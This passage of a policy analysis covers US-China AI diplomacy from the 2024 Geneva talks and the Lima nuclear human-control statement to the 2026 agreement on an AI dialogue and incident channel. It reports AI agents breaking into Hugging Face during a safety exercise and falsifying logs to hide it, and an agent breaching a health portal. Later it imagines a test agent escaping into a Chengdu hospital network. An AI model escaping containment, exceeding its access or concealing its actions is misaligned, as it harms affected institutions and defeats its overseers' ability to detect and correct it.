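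The make-up of the Chinese delegation could by itself have hurt the talks, because diplomats cannot discuss in detail how to test an AI model. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore recommend that both governments pair senior officials with technical experts. This is good advice, but a government picks its delegation to suit its aims. If Beijing had mainly wanted to discuss extreme risks, it could have let the technical ministries in its delegation lead. The mismatch was probably more a result of different priorities than a separate cause.

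The last explanation is a difference in urgency. Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang accepted in principle that AI required some cooperation, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours". He linked this to how the two countries thought about AI. American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Chinese policy put more weight on spreading existing AI through factories and other industries. Officials with that outlook would naturally worry more about a shortage of chips than about losing control of AI, which would seem abstract to them.

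Remler doubts that the Chinese side was so indifferent to AGI or so unaware of its dangers. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind on purpose. If he is right, the lack of urgency in Geneva was partly a bargaining position, as Center also roughly believes. Both interpretations fit what happened at the talks. Real indifference should fade as Chinese models become more capable and more dangerous, while a bargaining position could last as long as Beijing finds it useful.

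Later evidence gives some support to the view that China's indifference at Geneva was real but has since weakened. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. The Korea Times, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Company practice lagged behind, with only five of ten leading Chinese developers having published safety test results with any release in the previous year. By May 2026, Sullivan also thought that Chinese urgency had grown.

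The evidence favours the urgency explanation over the other two, partly because it also accounts for what happened after Geneva. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI risk when it took office, and the channel lapsed. Both governments then became more worried and agreed to new talks. Neither the choice of city nor the make-up of a delegation can explain that sequence. But other things changed over the same period, including the presidents' wider relationship, so the sequence doesn't prove that urgency was the cause. Greater urgency may also bring Chinese officials back to talks without changing what they ask for. In September 2026, Center still found it hard to imagine Beijing putting the risks of AI ahead of its geopolitical ambitions.

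## How was the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons reached, and what does it promise?

Six months after the Geneva talks, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The *South China Morning Post* had predicted that they would make a broader pledge, also covering drones, at their Woodside summit a year earlier. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI can still do much of the work that leads up to that decision.

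Outsiders know when officials met, what each government published and how the two countries later voted at the United Nations. They depend mostly on one participant, Jake Sullivan, for an account of the negotiation, and they have to infer what persuaded the Chinese side.

### The arms-control talks of 2023 and 2024

Sullivan described the goal publicly in June 2023, in a speech to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. He said the White House would try to draw China into arms-control talks. It would also seek a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Beijing soon broke off the talks but eventually accepted a version of the AI proposal.

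Biden and Xi agreed at a video summit in 2021 to move towards arms-control talks, according to Sullivan's account in Delaney's *Biden and Xi agree to move toward arms control talks*. Officials did not meet until 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, called it the first such meeting in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, received Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general of arms control, in Washington. The Americans asked for practical steps to reduce risk and more openness about China's nuclear forces, which the Pentagon expected to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Chinese account of the agenda included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, biological weapons and outer space. AI appears in neither government's account, as reported by Kuramitsu. A senior US official said afterwards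 that the Americans had not learned "anything new", and the two sides set no date for another round.

In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Those ideas may have included human control over nuclear use, but this is not clear from the quotation.

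On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of nuclear talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington had approved since the November 2023 meeting, including $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

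Four months later, with the arms-control talks still stalled, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use. Beijing evidently treated the two subjects separately. Sullivan did too when reporters in Lima asked him about arms control. He said arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers the practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. A government that wants to keep the size of its arsenal secret can promise human control without disclosing anything. This probably made the Lima statement easier for Beijing to accept than a second round with Stewart, though no Chinese official gives that reason in the accounts of the negotiation cited here.

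### China's refusal in Seoul

Two months before Lima, China had a chance to endorse a promise of human control. Governments met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 61 of the 96 countries there endorsed the closing document, the "Blueprint for Action", and 30 did not. The United States was among the 61 and China among the 30. China had endorsed the milder "call to action" from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

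The nuclear passage in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France already applied this formula to themselves, but the United States had dropped it from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

Beijing's refusal to sign the blueprint in this forum does not show that it wanted to keep open the option of letting AI launch nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the nuclear passage, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests, but the blueprint also dealt with AI in cyber operations, battlefield decisions and information operations, and Beijing could have objected to any of these. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) cited experts who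 said China had indicated at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding direct official statements on the matter.

The wording Xi accepted in Lima drops both "informing" and "executing". Perhaps the narrower scope persuaded him. He may also have preferred a promise between two great powers to a text that dozens of other governments had helped write. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, and Sullivan said he could not speak to Chinese decision-making.

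### From Beijing to Xi's hotel

The negotiation most likely took place in Sullivan's channel with Wang Yi, where Biden's aides had left the subject after Woodside. By late August 2024 the two men had met four times since May 2023, according to Sullivan (2024), who was then in Beijing for a fifth meeting. He spent 11 hours with senior Chinese officials on that trip. The Irish Times' *Xi Jinping and Joe Biden likely to meet by year's end* (2024) reported that they remained far apart on most issues but made enough progress to arrange a call between the presidents and a likely meeting before the end of the year. This gave officials on both sides a rough date to work towards. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that they drafted the nuclear sentence between August and November.

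In October the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. Nover (2024) wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that it explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. The accounts of Lima do not connect the memorandum to China's decision. It could have helped a little by showing China that the United States was giving its own agencies the rule it was asking China to affirm, but the United States had published a policy of human control two years earlier.

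The presidents met for 90 minutes at Xi's hotel. Sullivan said they were taking turns: Xi had hosted in Bali and Biden at Woodside. Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party official, and Wang Yi joined Xi. The presidents covered Taiwan, North Korean troops in Russia, the South China Sea, export controls, cyberattacks and detained Americans, which left little time for drafting. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter told Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the text ahead of time. He did not dispute this, but said the two sides had an agreement that day that they had not had at Woodside.

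### Why it took more than a year

Fourteen months later, Sullivan wrote that the negotiation had taken "more than a year" and gave two reasons for the delay. He wrote that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate understanding with Washington would "open daylight" between Beijing and Moscow.

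If the negotiation took more than a year, as Sullivan said, and ended on 16 November 2024, it must have started before the Woodside summit or within hours of it. His account therefore supports Lawfare's view that Washington sought a nuclear pledge at Woodside in 2023 and failed to get one. But he was describing his own achievement, and a one-sentence result looks more impressive if it took a long negotiation.

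The record supports his point about mistrust, since China had suspended one set of nuclear talks over an unrelated dispute. His point about Russia is harder to check. Russia was not invited to Seoul, so China was not following a Russian refusal there, although it may have wanted to avoid endorsing language that Russia had opposed elsewhere.

Russia may have been a reason for the eventual agreement as well as for the delay. Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, argued in a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on European security, that Russian officials' casual talk of using nuclear weapons had rattled the Chinese. In late 2022, he wrote, Xi responded to a request from Biden to warn Vladimir Putin against using one in Ukraine. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* also linked the concern about human control to Russian threats. But Sheridan's examples are of human leaders threatening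 to use nuclear weapons, and a rule that humans must decide would not restrain Putin. Sheridan also took Sullivan's remarks in Lima as a sign that the US and China had held much deeper nuclear talks than outsiders had guessed, but the remarks he quotes describe a risk both countries face and don't show how deep the talks were.

### What the sideline meeting contributed

Officials had finished the text before the presidents met. The meeting's best-documented contribution was to give them an occasion to announce it in both leaders' names.

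The meeting may also have served as a deadline, since it was Biden's last with Xi and his aides wanted to secure what they could before January. But the Woodside summit also had a fixed date and ended without a nuclear pledge, so a date alone cannot have been enough. It is also unclear whether the deadline put pressure on Beijing. Chinese officials let the American election pass without a second round of AI talks, and they could have delayed this statement too. They may have agreed to it because it let them show, without conceding much, that relations were stable during the handover, a point Xi emphasised in Lima, but this is a guess.

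Both governments attribute the affirmation to the presidents personally, and a Chinese official is very unlikely to have made such a promise without Xi's approval. But Xi could have approved it from Beijing, and the two governments could have published it after a telephone call. China's foreign ministry recorded that Xi met Biden "upon request", which suggests that the Americans wanted the meeting more than the Chinese did.

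### The sentence in English and Chinese

In the White House readout, the nuclear promise is a separate sentence in the middle of a paragraph on AI. The main Chinese readout, by Han and Yang of Xinhua, puts it in a clause at the end of a long sentence on AI governance: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. A fairly literal translation is "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". The grammar also allows "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would describe a policy already in place.

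On 17 November, the Chinese foreign ministry published an English text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), according to which the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American text uses identical words, which removes the doubt about whether the two sides agreed on the wording. The Lima meeting was much more successful than Woodside at producing agreed text.

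The Xinhua readout also omits two points in the White House readout: the need to address the risks of AI systems, and a call to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. Both appear in the ministry's overview, so a reader who compared only the two main readouts would have wrongly concluded that Beijing had avoided the subject of military AI.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in either government's main text, but the sentences around it do make the connection. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes it explicit by inserting "instead of AI" after "human control".

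The statement is a commitment, but a weakly worded one. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would present the sentence "as an agreement", but it uses the word "affirmed", and affirming a need is a little weaker than promising to meet it. In the Chinese readout, the presidents "agreed" (同意) to keep up the momentum of communication and to coordinate economic policy more closely, but the nuclear clause uses only "should" (应).

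### What the sentence covers and what it leaves out

When sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge what it is, and planners offer the leader a list of responses with targets. If the leader orders a nuclear launch, staff verify and transmit the order, and crews carry it out. The Lima sentence applies only to the leader's decision. It does not cover AI in early warning, targeting advice, war planning or the systems that transmit the order.

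In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the Lima statement by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which calls for human control over the whole nuclear command, control and communications system.

| Text | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
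| Lima statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons |

Limiting the promise to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaving out software that only advises, has some merit. Armed forces are unlikely to give up software that might help them spot a missile sooner, and both governments would probably have rejected a promise that ruled it out. The line between advising and deciding is also easier to state than one between acceptable and unacceptable kinds of advice.

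But the presidents did not define "human control". Read literally, the term covers a leader who says yes after thirty seconds as well as one who questions his advisers for twenty minutes. Automatic counterattacks are a harder case. The Deccan Herald article described how computers could still retaliate after a first strike had killed a country's leaders. If those leaders had switched the system on beforehand, they could claim that humans had already made the decision. The Lima sentence leaves unclear whether that is allowed.

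The statement also has no provision for verification, and the governments announced no meeting to develop it. Sullivan said he was "not projecting that there will be further steps". Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. They added that the Geneva talks on AI were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions, so there was no existing group of officials to develop the statement further.

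### A false alarm with a human in charge

A hypothetical example shows how much can go wrong within these limits. Suppose a country uses AI to combine satellite and radar data into a single warning assessment each day. The system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. The chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million.

Over a million days, the system would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being real. But false alarms would come about once in 270 years, so the officers on duty would never have seen one and would know the system as one that had never been wrong.

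One night the system reports an attack, with impact in fifteen minutes. A second program treats the report as fact and ranks the possible responses. The president asks whether the system has ever made a mistake. The general truthfully answers that it has not, and the president orders a launch.

The country has kept the Lima promise because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would at least have required it to involve people in "informing" the decision, for instance by having analysts examine the raw data before anyone woke the president. Analysts might defer to the machine too, a tendency known as automation bias. The General Assembly's resolution lists this among its concerns, along with misleading outputs and shortened time to respond.

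A better safeguard would be a second warning system of a different type, whose errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days, and a double alarm would almost certainly be real. Two governments could agree to require such a check without revealing much about their sensors. These odds change in a crisis, when an attack is more likely and unusual military activity may confuse both systems at once. Even so, the safeguard has to apply to the warning, because it is too late to add one by the time the president decides.

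### A first step, or a promise that cost nothing?

Sullivan argued for the statement on the grounds that governments have to start with basic principles and build from there. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in the field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. Nover called the statement a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months.

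The sceptical view is that a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons changes nothing if nobody intended to let it. One expert told Breaking Defense before the Woodside summit that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on the point. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already adopted the policy alone. Xi has gathered so much power that he has little reason to share the decision to use nuclear weapons with a computer program. The statement also does not require either country to remove a system, change a procedure or disclose anything.

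Sullivan answered that with Beijing "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and the year of negotiation partly supports him. Chinese officials must have seen some disadvantage in making the statement, whether in their relations with Moscow or in appearing to accept an American standard. But the sceptics are probably right that keeping the promise may require no sacrifice. The statement shows that the two governments could agree on a text about nuclear risk during a period of bad relations, but it is poor evidence that they would accept a restraint either of them found inconvenient.

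So far, the Lima statement has been useful mostly as a reference point. Resolution 80/23 takes note of the Lima affirmation by date and urges other states to make similar declarations. In 2025, an expert commission linked to the REAIM summits went further and called for a legally binding instrument to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" under human control, according to *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The commission's wording is almost as narrow as the Lima statement's.

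### The statement after Biden

When asked in Lima whether he had assurances that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." The new administration's votes at the United Nations were the first public, though indirect, indication of its attitude toward the agreement.

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed the draft of resolution 80/23 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the nine included the United States, Russia, North Korea, France and Britain. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

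The United States opposed the resolution even though it cites the Lima affirmation with approval, and China declined to support it. This does not necessarily mean that either country has retreated from Lima, because the resolution goes far beyond what the presidents affirmed. It covers entire command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines on how they will keep those systems under human control. France and Britain also voted against it, although it cites their policy too, which is broader than the Lima statement. A government can believe that humans should decide on nuclear use and still object to the General Assembly making demands about its command systems.

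The American explanation that Klare quotes was about a companion resolution on military AI in general. The delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden, so its attitude to UN texts on military AI had hardened. Klare treats the vote on nuclear systems as part of the same outlook, which is reasonable. But the objection is to the UN as a forum, so it does not apply to a bilateral promise.

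By late February 2026, 40 states had endorsed the document from the third REAIM summit, but neither China nor the United States had, according to RSIS (2026). At least one of them had signed at each of the previous two summits. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that in October the disarmament committee approved a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China voting against and the United States abstaining. That vote is better evidence of how the two countries treat multilateral nuclear texts than of how they treat AI. Resolution 80/23 placed AI in nuclear command systems on the agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

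None of these votes withdrew the Lima statement, but they make it less likely that the two governments will widen it through the UN. They could still widen it bilaterally. After Shenzhen, Scott Bessent reported a promise on military AI that would have gone well beyond nuclear weapons, but China has not confirmed it, so the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment.

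## What AI commitments came from the state visits of 2026?

US President Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Chinese President Xi made one to Washington in September. After the Beijing visit, China announced a government dialogue on AI, but the White House left it out of its list of results. After the Washington visit, both governments announced the dialogue in nearly the same words, along with a communication channel for AI incidents. They did not explain how the channel would work.

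### Why AI returned to the agenda

The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI risk until Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026. People in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. The danger to banks alarmed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After meeting the heads of the largest American banks, he advised colleagues that the government should review new models when companies release them. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary.

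Bessent also led the American side in trade talks with China, so he could already raise the subject with senior Chinese officials. He told CNBC the aim was a "protocol" on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Both governments can share that aim, because a criminal group with a powerful hacking tool could attack banks in either country.

American officials also worried that China itself would obtain the technology. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training their own systems on the models' output, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Semafor. American officials were therefore proposing to work with China on restricting who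 could obtain advanced models, while some of them thought Chinese companies should not obtain them.

Opinion in Congress on AI talks with China did not follow party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI.

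In the weeks before Trump left for Beijing, his administration began to explore an AI channel with China, a move that the Los Angeles Times' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026) called "a dramatic reversal". On the Sunday before the visit, a senior official told reporters that the two countries should have a channel of communication on AI, but that its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

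### Two accounts of the Beijing visit

On 17 May, two days after the visit ended, the White House published a fact sheet on the results. It does not mention AI, but it lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in agricultural purchases, and two new institutions, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

Two days later, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, about AI. He replied that the presidents had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

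Trump gave a half-hearted confirmation when Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, saying, "That could be. We talked about it." He added that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but said he wanted some. Bessent was more definite, saying the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking.

Both governments said publicly that they would talk about AI, but only China said so in an official statement of what the presidents had agreed. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and governance for the good of all countries, while Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. The outcome is close to what Biden and Xi achieved at Woodside in 2023, but weaker in one respect, because the White House included AI in its readout of that meeting.

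The omission may reflect how recent the administration's interest was. The Beijing visit launched standing boards for trade and investment, which officials had ready, but the AI channel had no agreed form when Trump arrived. He may also have preferred not to publicize cooperation in a field where he was boasting of an American lead. No direct evidence supports either explanation. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on technology relations, described the promise of the newly announced channels as "uncertain".

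### Preparing for September

Relations worsened over the summer. Washington imposed extra tariffs on Chinese exports over forced labour, the Pentagon put Chinese technology companies on a military blacklist, and the Federal Communications Commission banned new imports of Chinese humanoid robots. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who had attended the state banquet in May, called relations "fragile" in WWNO's *Trump set to greet Xi for high-stakes state visit* (2026).

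On 21 July, Reuters reported that the US and China planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit. The talks would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relayed the Reuters story. Asia Times reported claims in Chinese state media that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten controls on China's AI industry anyway.

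Meanwhile, two incidents had illustrated the kind of accident that a channel might deal with. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cited both cases in its account of the plans for a channel.

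The public argument about AI risk did not bring the two governments closer at first. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, several heads of American AI companies called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports both reactions and adds that the rhetoric had cooled by the summit.

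The AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, four days before the presidents met, as part of the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence, at the end of a report on trade.

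China's commerce ministry later called the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 for what the Chinese government described as the "first meeting of the inter-governmental dialogue" on AI.

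Moving AI into the trade talks changed who was in charge. In Geneva, according to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania had led the Chinese side, with support from the technology agencies. The New York talks were led by a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary, who had far more authority to make decisions. The trade consultations had also reached their eighth round, while the Geneva dialogue had met only once.

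The disadvantage is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so putting AI safety on their agenda makes it easier for either side to demand something in return, such as looser export controls. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. They also wanted technical experts in the room, but neither Chinese account of the New York session mentions any.

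In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel during that weekend's meetings. As in Lima, officials seem to have done most of the work before the presidents met.

### The September texts side by side

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a few hours later. The American wording in the table comes from a reprint, Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

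| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
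| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Apart from the names, the two governments' sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The dialogue and the channel count as commitments because both governments announced that they had agreed to them. The two versions match as closely as those of the Lima statement and are much more specific than the Woodside wording.

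Both the dialogue and the channel were existing ideas, though. Biden and Xi had promised government talks on AI in 2023, and China had announced a dialogue in May. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced at Woodside that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI. In September both governments publicly agreed to set one up.

The American text sets the meeting for "by" November and the Chinese text for "in" November, so a meeting in October would satisfy only the American text. A meeting in November would satisfy the Chinese text and, as "by" is usually read, the American one too. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the date as a reference to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where the presidents expected to meet next. Both texts also refer to the "next exchange", which implies that one had already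 taken place. That was presumably the session in New York, in which case the new dialogue grew out of the trade talks rather than out of Geneva.

The new name was Trump's idea, and he argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Four days after the fact sheet, he signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Chinese text says "AI" throughout and does not include the American claim that both leaders agreed to use the new term. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, carried a Chinese spokesperson's statement that Beijing respected the American wording, a courtesy that does not commit China to adopting the term.

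The name could cause trouble if the two governments read it differently. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude most AI accidents so far. Trump's order treats the new term as a replacement for the old one, so an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" should mean the same thing. The fact sheet makes this slightly less clear by applying the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without specifying them.

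The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than either text, saying that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Beijing Review's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House made no such claim, so this is only China's account. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump, by contrast, had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and had added that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi spoke of the two countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control.

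The better text from the September state visit is probably due more to preparation than to having three days in Washington instead of an hour or two beside a summit. The Beijing visit in May was also a three-day state visit, but it produced less on AI than the 90-minute Lima meeting. In May the Trump administration had been interested in a channel for only a few weeks. By September officials had been considering it for four months and had just discussed it at a high level, after a summer of incidents that gave both governments more reason to want it.

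### What an incident channel needs

Reporters compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up such a line is easier than using it, because someone has to know that an incident has happened, decide that it is serious enough to report, describe it without giving away secrets, and reach a person on the other side who can act.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. In both the Hugging Face and Australian cases, the agents ran on a private company's models. A government cannot warn others about such an accident if it learns of it from the newspapers. In May, Bessent said the companies' cooperation with the US government was entirely voluntary.

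The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Chan's threshold is higher, since an agent can gain unauthorised access without causing serious harm.

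The channel also needs staff with technical training. Triolo suggested that they could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical systems should pass quickly from technical staff to both leaders.

Officials would probably write these rules in the dialogue and use the channel when something went wrong, so each depends on the other. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum for this, partly modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. They also urge the governments to build the channel before a crisis, because officials who have never spoken are unlikely to trust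 each other's first message.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Chan gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A hypothetical case of such an attack shows what each part of the system would have to do.

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find weaknesses in software, on a network the company believes is sealed off from the internet. At one in the morning in Washington, the agent gets out and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is one in the afternoon. The company's engineers notice at five, and the hospital's patient records stop working at six.

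The company has to report the escape at once. A three-day deadline would be useless here, and even a strict rule depends on the company noticing the escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. If this agent does the same, the company may not notice, and the hospital may find the intruder first and trace it to servers in the United States. To Chinese officials, this would look like an American attack on a hospital. A scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warned that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, so that Beijing can ask what is happening before it decides how to respond.

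Under Triolo's threshold, the US government could send a warning soon after five, because the agent is already inside a Chinese network, whereas under Chan's it might wait until the records fail at six. The hospital could use that hour to disconnect its systems. But agents may enter many unimportant websites by mistake, and a government that reported every case would make the serious ones harder to notice and repeatedly reveal its companies' failures to a rival. One compromise would be to report any unauthorised access to a short list of places, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, even if the agent has done no damage.

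Someone also has to be awake to receive the warning, because office hours in one capital are night in the other. The time difference is 12 or 13 hours, depending on the season. The official in Beijing needs enough technical knowledge to understand the warning and enough authority to have the hospital act on it.

The hardest question is what the warning should contain. To protect itself, the hospital needs to know which internet addresses the agent is using, which accounts it has taken over and how to lock it out, but not how the company trained the model. Describing the flaw that let the agent in would help the hospital repair its software, but it could also show Chinese intelligence a way into every other organisation that uses the same software, including American ones. Evidence sent back from the hospital might reveal how China monitors its networks. One leaked or exploited warning could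 persuade a government never to send another, and Triolo said that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

After the warning, the company would shut down the machines that run the agent, and the hospital would disconnect the affected systems and work on paper. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether it was an accident, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could tell the same story. A warning that arrives before the damage is fairly good evidence of an accident, because attackers rarely help their victims escape, whereas an explanation is easy to invent afterwards. The credibility of an early warning is another argument for the lower threshold.

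Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is best suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. The channel could still be useful if a criminal group used a model from one country to attack a hospital in the other.

By the end of September the two governments had agreed only to create a bilateral channel for AI incidents. They had not published a threshold, named the offices that would run the channel or set rules for handling sensitive information, and neither had announced a reporting duty for companies as part of the agreement. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

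### Was it worth a state visit?

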